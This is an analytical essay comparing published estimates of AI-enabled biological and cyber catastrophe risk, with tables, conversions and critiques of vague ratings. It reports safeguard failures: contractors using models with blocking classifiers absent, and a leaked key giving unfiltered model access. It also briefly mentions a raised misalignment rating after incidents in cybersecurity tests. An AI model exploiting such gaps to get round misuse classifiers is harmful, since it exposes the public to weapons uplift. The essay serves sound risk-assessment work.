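When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 look through everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from authorised attempts to test the models, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the authorised tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to get help with a weapon by asking openly. It is weaker evidence that nobody got such help through harmless-looking questions, because the model may not have flagged those.

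A rough calculation also suggests that the gap did little harm. In Righetti's AI scenario, 0.06 science graduates per million attempt an attack each year. At that rate, the expected number of attackers among 50,000 contractors would be 0.003 a year. But this assumes that nobody became a contractor in order to get access. Anthropic now thinks that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance testing models for dangerous answers.

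In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. That model ran without blocking classifiers for about two weeks of the period when they had access. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it within 90 minutes.

The estimate of one day in five to ten assumed that the classifiers were running, so it did not account for the contractor gap. The classifiers were running for most users, so the estimate could have been right about public jailbreaks even while 50,000 people needed no jailbreak. Anthropic concedes that finding the gap makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

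Unnoticed failures matter more when the safeguards otherwise look strong. Suppose safeguards leave 10% of the AI-added risk when they work, and there is a 5% chance that they do nothing against the attackers who matter. The expected share of risk left is then 14.5% (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100%). If better classifiers cut the 10% to 1%, the expected share falls only to about 6%, most of it from the chance of an unnoticed failure. At that point, checking that the classifiers are running everywhere would reduce the risk more than making them harder to jailbreak.

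In August 2026, Anthropic corrected its earlier rating. It wrote that the February report had not considered the contractor platforms, and that the risk at the time had been "low" rather than "very low". Because neither term has a stated probability, readers can't tell whether the company now thinks the risk was slightly higher or ten times as high. In the same report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", this time because of its uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

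### Marginal and absolute risk

In February, Anthropic believed that its marginal risk, meaning the risk its own systems add, was "very low but not negligible". It believed the absolute risk would also be "very low but not negligible" if every developer were like Anthropic.

Neither is the residual risk that a health ministry would want to know. The following figures are invented:

| World | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
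|---|---|
| No AI | 0.15% |
| Other developers' models as they are | 0.60% |
| The same, plus Anthropic's models | 0.62% |
| Every developer's models and safeguards like Anthropic's | 0.25% |

Here Anthropic's marginal risk is 0.02 percentage points and its absolute risk is 0.10 points, the amount by which the last row exceeds the world without AI. But the third row corresponds to the real world, where AI adds 0.47 points and the residual risk is 0.62%. Both of Anthropic's ratings could be fair even if AI as a whole made an epidemic about four times as likely.

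A company's marginal risk also falls when other companies are careless. If a rival's model will help anyone who asks, attackers have little reason to try to get past Claude's safeguards, so Claude adds almost no risk. If the rival then improves its safeguards, some of those attackers may turn to Claude, and Anthropic's marginal risk rises even though its own practices haven't changed. The absolute figure doesn't have this problem, so it is a better measure of how responsibly a company behaves. But it is a poor forecast, because other developers don't all use the same safeguards.

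### A probability range for new kinds of weapon

The August report does contain a probability, but for a different danger. Anthropic separately assesses new biological and chemical weapons, which could do more damage than any known one and would probably require a well-funded programme. According to Mowshowitz, the company gives these estimates for the three steps involved:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
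| A given programme attempts to design such a weapon | 1–10% |
| An attempt succeeds | 1–10% |
| Somebody uses the weapon or it escapes, per decade | 5–20% |

For a single programme, multiplying the three low estimates gives 1 in 200,000 per decade, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz reports an overall risk of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are exactly ten times the single-programme figures, so Anthropic seems to have assumed about ten programmes.

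The range corresponds to 0.0005% to 0.2% a year, a factor of 400. Each end requires all three estimates to be at their extremes together, so if the individual estimates are sound, the true figure is more likely to lie in between. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,000 per decade, or 0.01% a year.

Even small probabilities can imply large expected losses. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. By one estimate that Anthropic quotes, the pandemic reduced world output by $13.8 trillion up to 2024. Ten times that would be $138 trillion, so the expected annual loss would be about $14 billion at the midpoint, $0.7 billion at the low end and $276 billion at the high end. The February report rated this danger "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". "Low" fits the whole range if it refers to probability, but it's hard to apply to the upper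 part if it refers to expected harm.

Mowshowitz thinks even the high end may be too low. He thinks large states that believed they could succeed would be much more than 1–10% likely to try, and that the history of accidents makes 5–20% per decade look low for use or escape. He also points out that people often underestimate a risk when they describe it as a chain of unlikely events. He doesn't make clear whether the range assumes safeguards, or how much of the risk would exist without AI, so the range can't be used as an estimate of residual or AI-added risk.

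### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines when the company's models need extra safeguards, counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition is more precise than Anthropic's "catastrophic", but it doesn't include a probability. It also covers smaller events than most of the biological forecasts do. An attack that killed 5,000 people would qualify, but it would fall below Righetti's threshold of 10,000 deaths and the expert panel's threshold of 100,000.

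OpenAI and Anthropic both define the capability levels that trigger safeguards in words rather than numbers. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares these definitions. OpenAI's "High" level and Anthropic's equivalent apply to AI that can substantially help novices create or obtain dangerous weapons, while the next level up applies to AI that can substantially help experts develop new threats. The definitions don't specify how much help is substantial, so two companies could agree on them and still disagree about whether a given model had reached a level.

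A decision to add safeguards or delay a release is also hard to translate into a probability. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic had used the same reasoning for Opus 4 in 2025. A company following this policy might act at a 5% chance or a 60% chance, so outsiders learn only that the chance wasn't negligible. The policy is a sensible precaution, but readers who take "couldn't rule out" to mean "probably has" may overestimate the danger.

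### Executives' guesses and counts of blocked misuse

Executives sometimes give numbers that their companies' documents don't. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 25%. He was answering a question about his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, a term he said he hated. The 25% covers every way that AI could go wrong, has no stated deadline and includes systems that don't exist yet. It therefore doesn't contradict his company's rating of "very low" for one kind of misuse of its current models, and it can't serve as an estimate of biological or cyber risk.

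Companies also publish cases of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported* (2026) reports that these cases included research that could have led to biological weapons. The cases are evidence that some people attempt such misuse, which matters because the number of attempts is among the weakest inputs in any model of biological risk. But they don't show how many attempts the company missed. If it caught ten, it missed about one at a 90% detection rate, but 40 at a 20% rate.

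The threat report also uses "uplift" to mean the increase in harm, judged by speed, scale and depth, so its uplift can't be compared with the 2.53 from the trial of attack plans.

### Are ratings in words good enough?

The best argument for verbal ratings is that the evidence may not support anything more precise. Anthropic gives three reasons why it can't translate its test results into real-world risk: it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and it has to test harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. The difficulty remains with newer models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic holds its judgement about new biological weapons "with some uncertainty" and keeps the same biological safeguards as for the previous model.

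A company may also need a rating that people with different views can accept. Anthropic writes that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood for the dangers of automated research. According to a review by Claude that the company published, the August decision to raise the rating for misalignment was "genuinely contested" among senior staff. If such a group were forced to agree on 0.03%, few of them would believe it. Once a company publishes a number, people also quote it without its conditions, as they did with the expert panel's 1.5%.

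A reader can still criticise a verbal rating by examining the argument for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does this for another part of the February report, which rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, though it had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR would have had much less to examine if Anthropic had given a probability without an argument.

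Even so, the case against relying on words alone is stronger. Mowshowitz complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so choosing between them depends on a general impression. Nobody can compare such a rating with another company's, check it against later events, or weigh it against the benefits of releasing the model. That last problem is awkward for Anthropic, which concludes in the same report that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society. Brent and McKelvey warn that flawed safety assessments can create a false sense of security, and a vague rating makes such flaws harder to notice.

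Uncertainty is also a poor reason to leave out numbers, because a company can express it with a wide range. The range for new weapons spans a factor of 400, yet it is more informative than "low". It led Mowshowitz to question particular steps, and it shows that the company can't rule out a 2% chance per decade of something much worse than COVID-19. A range for known weapons, with and without the safeguards, would be at least as useful.

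Short of that, developers could define the words they use for likelihood. The twelve experts whose assessment Righetti used defined "remote" as 0–5%. A footnote to Anthropic's chapter on sabotage by AI gives 50% or more as an example of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a catastrophe. If "very low" had meant an annual probability below 1 in 10,000, and "low" had meant 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, readers of the August correction would have known roughly how much the contractor gap had changed the company's risk estimate.

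## Putting the estimates on one scale

Most of the biological estimates are probabilities and most of the cyber estimates are sums of money, so they need separate tables. Each table should use the same length of time for all its figures and show which kind of average each one is.

### Converting periods, averages and deaths

Saeri and colleagues asked about five years, while most of the biological studies give a risk for one. If the risk stays constant, a five-year probability P converts like this:

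yearly probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/5)

A 10% chance over five years is then about 2.1% a year. The Delphi panel's 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks becomes 4.6% a year, and its 12% estimate with mitigations becomes 2.5%.

The risk probably won't stay constant while AI improves quickly. If it doubled every year, the same 10% total would include about 0.3% in the first year, 1.4% in the third and 5.3% in the fifth. The other panels considered 2028, which is mostly the third year of the Delphi study's period, since that period began in late 2025. In this example, the simple conversion would overstate the risk for 2028 by about half.

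The choice of averaging method can matter more. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, pooled three estimates (10%, 2% and 0.8%) of the risk of an accidental biological or chemical disaster. The table shows the results of pooling them in three ways, with and without an invented fourth estimate of 0.0001%.

| Average | Three forecasters | With the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 1.4% |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.3% | 3.2% |
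| Geometric mean | 2.5% | 0.2% |

The geometric mean of n estimates is the nth root of their product. Samotsvety used it and reported 2.6%, slightly more than the geometric mean of the rounded estimates. It suits estimates that differ by large factors, but a single tiny estimate can lower it more than tenfold. The median is less affected by very high or very low estimates.

A reader who wants to estimate expected harm, and who thinks every forecaster is equally likely to be right, should use the arithmetic mean, which can be several times the median. In the panel that predicted the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute found a median risk of 0.3%, and a quarter of the first answers were 1% or more. The mean was therefore at least about 0.33%. If the top quarter averaged 8%, the mean was at least about 2.1%, or seven times the median.

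Converting a probability into expected deaths requires an assumption about how many people the event kills. By the 2025 panel's median estimates, AI adds 0.1 percentage points of annual risk with safeguards in place (0.4% instead of 0.3%). The panel considered an event that kills at least 100,000 people, so this is at least 100 expected deaths a year. In one appendix, Righetti assumes an average epidemic kills 300,000 people, and in his model he assumes 2.5 million. With those figures, the same added risk would mean 300 or 2,500 expected deaths a year.

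### The biological estimates

The central values in this table are all yearly probabilities. Cells are empty where the cited publication gives no figure.

| Estimate | Event | Actors | Period | Safeguards assumed | Central value | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 panel, no condition | Over 100,000 deaths | Anyone, accidents included | 2028 | Whatever respondents expected | 0.3% (median) | |
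| Same panel, AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | Over 100,000 deaths | Anyone, accidents included | 2028 | None specified | 1.25% (median) | |
| Same panel and capability, with safeguards | Over 100,000 deaths | Anyone, accidents included | 2028 | Closed weights, jailbreak protection, DNA screening | 0.4% (median) | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, trial panel, first answers | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | Anyone, accidents included | 2028 | Whatever respondents expected | 0.3% (median) | Middle half: 0.005% to 1% |
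| Same panel, after the trial results | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | Anyone, accidents included | 2028 | Whatever respondents expected | 0.2% (median) | |
| *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters | Bioweapon that kills over 100,000 | States and others | 2022 to 2050 | Whatever respondents expected | About 0.7% (from medians) | |
| Righetti, baseline | At least 10,000 deaths | One to five people | One year | None new | 0.15% (median) | 90% interval: 0.02% to 1.4% |
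| Righetti, with AI help | At least 10,000 deaths | One to five people | One year | None new | 1.05% (median) | 90% interval: 0.15% to 12.75% |
| Righetti's reviewers, baseline | At least 10,000 deaths | One to five people | One year | None new | 0.1% (median) | 90% interval: 0.01% to 1% |
| Righetti's reviewers, with AI help | At least 10,000 deaths | One to five people | One year | None new | 0.6% (median) | 90% interval: 0.1% to 3.3% |
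| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar | Anyone; all weapons and cyberattacks | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Existing practice | 4.6% (mean) | 95% interval for the mean: 3.2% to 6.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues, with mitigations | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar | Anyone; all weapons and cyberattacks | Late 2025 to late 2030 | "Pragmatic" efforts | 2.5% (mean) | |
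| Anthropic, new weapons | Use or escape of a new kind of weapon | Well-funded programmes | A decade | | | 0.0005% to 0.2% |

Anthropic's rating for known weapons, "low", has no place in such a table.

The figure from the 2022 tournament needed the most conversion. The superforecasters expected 0.15 attacks of this size by states and 0.038 by others up to 2050. That makes 0.188 attacks in about 28 years, or 0.7% a year, though adding two medians gives only an approximate total. The tournament's biorisk experts gave a median of zero for both kinds of attack. Yet their median for human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. The analysis suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. Or the experts may have had in mind a route that the questions didn't cover, such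 as an AI that releases a pathogen itself. Only seven of the experts completed the final survey, so both of their answers are weak evidence.

### The cyber estimates

The Delphi estimate also covers cyberattacks, but it has no dollar value and appears only in the first table. The central values in this table are yearly damage, and "added" marks figures that exclude the baseline.

| Estimate | Event | Actors | Period | Safeguards assumed | Central value | Spread |
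|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti, past record | Worms that cost at least $1 billion | Anyone | 2009 to 2025 | | About $1 billion | |
| Their experts, no further AI progress | First worm that costs at least $10 billion | Hobbyists to states | 2026 | | $2.4 billion | 90% interval: $0.47 billion to $12 billion |
| Their superforecasters, no further AI progress | First worm that costs at least $10 billion | Hobbyists to states | 2026 | | $0.99 billion | 90% interval: $0.11 billion to $7.8 billion |
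| Their experts, total damage with the capability | All data-damaging worms | Hobbyists to states | 2026 | None, open weights | $67 billion | |
| Their superforecasters, total damage with the capability | All data-damaging worms | Hobbyists to states | 2026 | None, open weights | $33 billion | |
| Their risk model | First major worm | Hobbyists to states | One year | None, open weights | $1 billion to $10 billion added | Intervals span a factor of 10 to 100 |
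| Anterola and colleagues, open weights | Ten types of attack | Criminals and states | One year | None | $135.8 billion added | |
| Anterola and colleagues, public access | Ten types of attack | Criminals and states | One year | No safety filters | $67.9 billion added | |
| Anterola and colleagues, safety filters | Ten types of attack | Criminals and states | One year | Filters on public access | $39.3 billion added | |
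| Murray and colleagues | Nine narrow scenarios | Amateurs to states | One year | None | | |

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results, so their central value is blank in this table. Only Anterola and colleagues give a dollar estimate with safeguards in place, and it depends on assumed release factors. Halstead and Righetti call their figures order-of-magnitude guides, and all the figures in this table are probably best treated that way.

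### Disagreement within and between studies

The trial panel's individual answers varied far more than the published medians do. The middle half of the panel's first answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that corresponds to anything from one such outbreak every 20,000 years to one every century.

Even the 15 people who had forecast the trial best disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. The panel agreed more closely about a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, where the middle half predicted, after learning the original results, that 6% to 7.5% of the AI group would succeed. For that forecast they had a known success rate to start from, and no such number exists for deliberate epidemics.

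The answers about epidemics also moved closer together in the second survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute takes as a sign of consensus. People with extreme views may have learned from the results and from one another's forecasts, or they may have become less willing to disagree with the group.

Righetti's eleven reviewers disagreed as well. For some inputs, one reviewer's 90% interval lay entirely outside another's, so at least one of the two intervals must miss the true value. Their uncertainty also grew with each stage of the calculation. The group's range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of people capable of an attack, 100 for the risk of an epidemic, and 1,000 for expected deaths.

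The medians are much closer together. Without a dangerous new capability, they range from 0.1% for Righetti's reviewers to 0.3% for the institute's two recent panels, or up to 0.7% if the tournament's superforecasters are included. With such a capability and no safeguards specified, they range from 0.6% to 1.5%. For each kind of condition, the biological medians from the institute and GovAI are within a factor of ten of each other, except for the tournament experts' median of zero.

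### Why the medians agree

Part of the explanation is that a median is fairly stable even when individual answers vary widely. If two panels of 46 and 77 people came from the same pool, and the pool's answers varied as widely as the trial panel's, a rough calculation suggests that their medians would typically differ by a factor of two or three. This calculation treats the answers as symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The real medians differ by about that much or less, so asking similar people twice would be expected to produce medians this close, whatever the true risk is.

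The estimates come from overlapping groups of people. Righetti wrote the GovAI biology report, co-wrote the worm report, and is the second author of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study. That study's first author, Bridget Williams, also co-wrote the institute's posts on the 2022 tournament and the trial forecasts. Righetti used the 2025 panel's answers in his model and recruited his five superforecaster reviewers from that panel. The institute recommended them for the quality of their answers.

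One of the expert reviewers, Rocco Casagrande, owns Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy whose 2016 study was one of the main sources for the estimated chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. The report also lists him as a managing director at Deloitte, which graded the attack plans in Anthropic's trial.

The Delphi study is more independent, though not completely. Many of its authors were also panellists, and the list includes Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and at least two people whom Halstead and Righetti thank for comments on the worm report.

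None of this is improper. Few people know both biosecurity and forecasting, and Righetti openly describes most of these connections. But if the 2025 panel was wrong about how often amateurs succeed in a laboratory, his model includes part of that error, so any agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

Halstead and Righetti cite several studies in which the average or median of a group was more accurate than its individual members. They explain this by saying that both random and systematic errors tend to cancel out. Random errors do, but an error that everyone shares stays in the average however many people contribute. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, then n forecasters are worth only as much as

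n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 46 is worth about two independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.1, it is worth about eight. Nobody has measured the correlation for questions like these, and nobody can until there are outcomes to measure it against.

Halstead and Righetti mention a 2026 study in which a small number of skilled traders accounted for much of the accuracy of prediction markets, so it might help to use only the best forecasters' estimates. But traders show their skill by being right many times on questions that resolve often, and forecasts of a large human-caused epidemic can't be tested that way.

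Estimates can also differ when the same team produces them. The worm study had one team and largely one set of respondents, but its two methods of estimating baseline damage gave results that differed by a factor of six for experts and ten for superforecasters.

### Different questions or different beliefs

Some gaps in the tables exist only because the estimates address different questions. Differences in the questions can also make two figures match when they otherwise would not.

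Righetti's 0.15% is half the institute's 0.3%, but it may be the higher estimate when both are limited to similar actors. His figure covers only individuals and tiny groups, while the institute's also includes states. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters attributed only about a fifth of expected large attacks to non-state actors. If the institute's 2025 panel thought the same, terrorists and lone individuals would account for at most 0.06 percentage points of its 0.3%, and less if the 0.3% includes accidents. Righetti's estimate would then be at least 2.5 times the panel's. The estimates also use different death thresholds, 100,000 for the institute and 10,000 for Righetti, but this explains almost none of the difference, because in his model about 95% of epidemics that pass the lower threshold also pass the higher one.

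The agreement about AI is even more misleading. The panel gave 1.25% for a world in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, while Righetti's 1.05% assumes that AI raises science graduates' success rate only from 1% to 11%. If half of non-experts succeed in Righetti's model, and "non-experts" means only science graduates, the yearly risk is about 2% with the original share of people who try and 3.6% with his increased share. If "non-experts" means everyone without a doctorate in laboratory biology, the corresponding risks are about 7% and 13%.

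All of these are higher than 1.25%. Either the panel thought far fewer people would try, or it had more confidence in the obstacles after the laboratory stage, or it didn't think through how many people "half of non-experts" is. The first two would be real differences of belief that don't show in the matching headline figures. The third would mean the panel didn't answer the question as worded.

By contrast, the large gap between Righetti's model and the Delphi study may reflect little disagreement. In Righetti's model, about half of all epidemics kill a million people or more, so with AI help the yearly risk of one that large is about 0.5%. The Delphi panel's figure of 4.6% a year is about nine times that. But the Delphi category also includes states, other weapons, cyberattacks and losses of $100 billion, and its figure is a mean, which can be much higher than the median. In the invented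 Delphi panel with a mean of 21% and a median of 5%, the median converts to only 1.0% a year. The broader category could easily account for the remaining factor of two. The two groups may still disagree, but these figures aren't evidence that they do.

In the worm study, the median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage with the capability available, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. Both groups answered the same question from the same summary of the evidence, so they seem to disagree about the risk itself, although there were only eight experts. Their two baselines for damage differ mostly because only one of the questions allowed for damage in the trillions of dollars.

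The 200-fold range within the trial panel is the most likely to reflect pure disagreement, since everyone read the same wording, but some of it may come from misunderstanding. When asked whether a design capable of causing an epidemic exists, some members of the 2025 panel who were more than 95% sure that one does pointed to past pandemics, which might not spread the same way today. Many respondents also seemed unsure whether to account for public health measures.

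People also struggle to tell very small probabilities apart. Righetti cites research showing that it is hard to judge whether something happens once in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years without a long record of observations. Fifty years without an attack is too short a record to distinguish 0.005% from 0.05%, so two people who give those answers may have the same information and no specific disagreement.

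More detailed models don't necessarily settle such disputes. Righetti notes that the researchers Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached very different conclusions because they disagreed about the inputs.

### What a death is worth in dollars

Adding the two tables together requires a value in dollars for each death. Righetti uses $8.75 million. Other sources imply very different values when they treat a number of deaths and a sum of money as equally serious:

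| Source | Deaths | Money | Implied value of one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, trial panel | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's definition of severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

These organisations weigh deaths against financial losses differently, which affects what each estimate covers. By Righetti's valuation, a million deaths would be worth $8.75 trillion, almost 90 times the financial loss that the Delphi study treats as equally catastrophic. None of the organisations meant to put a price on life, and a survey's thresholds for deaths and financial losses don't have to represent equal harm.

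Which danger looks worse also depends on the dollar value placed on a death. For the smallest events that count, and with no new AI capability, the 2025 panel's 0.3% chance of 100,000 deaths comes to 300 expected deaths a year, and the worm experts' 12% chance of $10 billion in damage comes to $1.2 billion. The two are equal if a death is valued at $4 million. At $8.75 million, the epidemic is more than twice as bad, and at $100,000 it is only a fortieth as bad.

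Readers could not simply add the figures, even after agreeing on a value. Righetti's headline figure counts deaths but not economic damage, illness or lost schooling. Halstead and Righetti count only economic damage, so their figure excludes deaths caused by a worm shutting down a hospital. The AI scenarios also assume different capabilities, one in the laboratory and one in hacking, and neither study estimates how likely both are to arrive in the same year.
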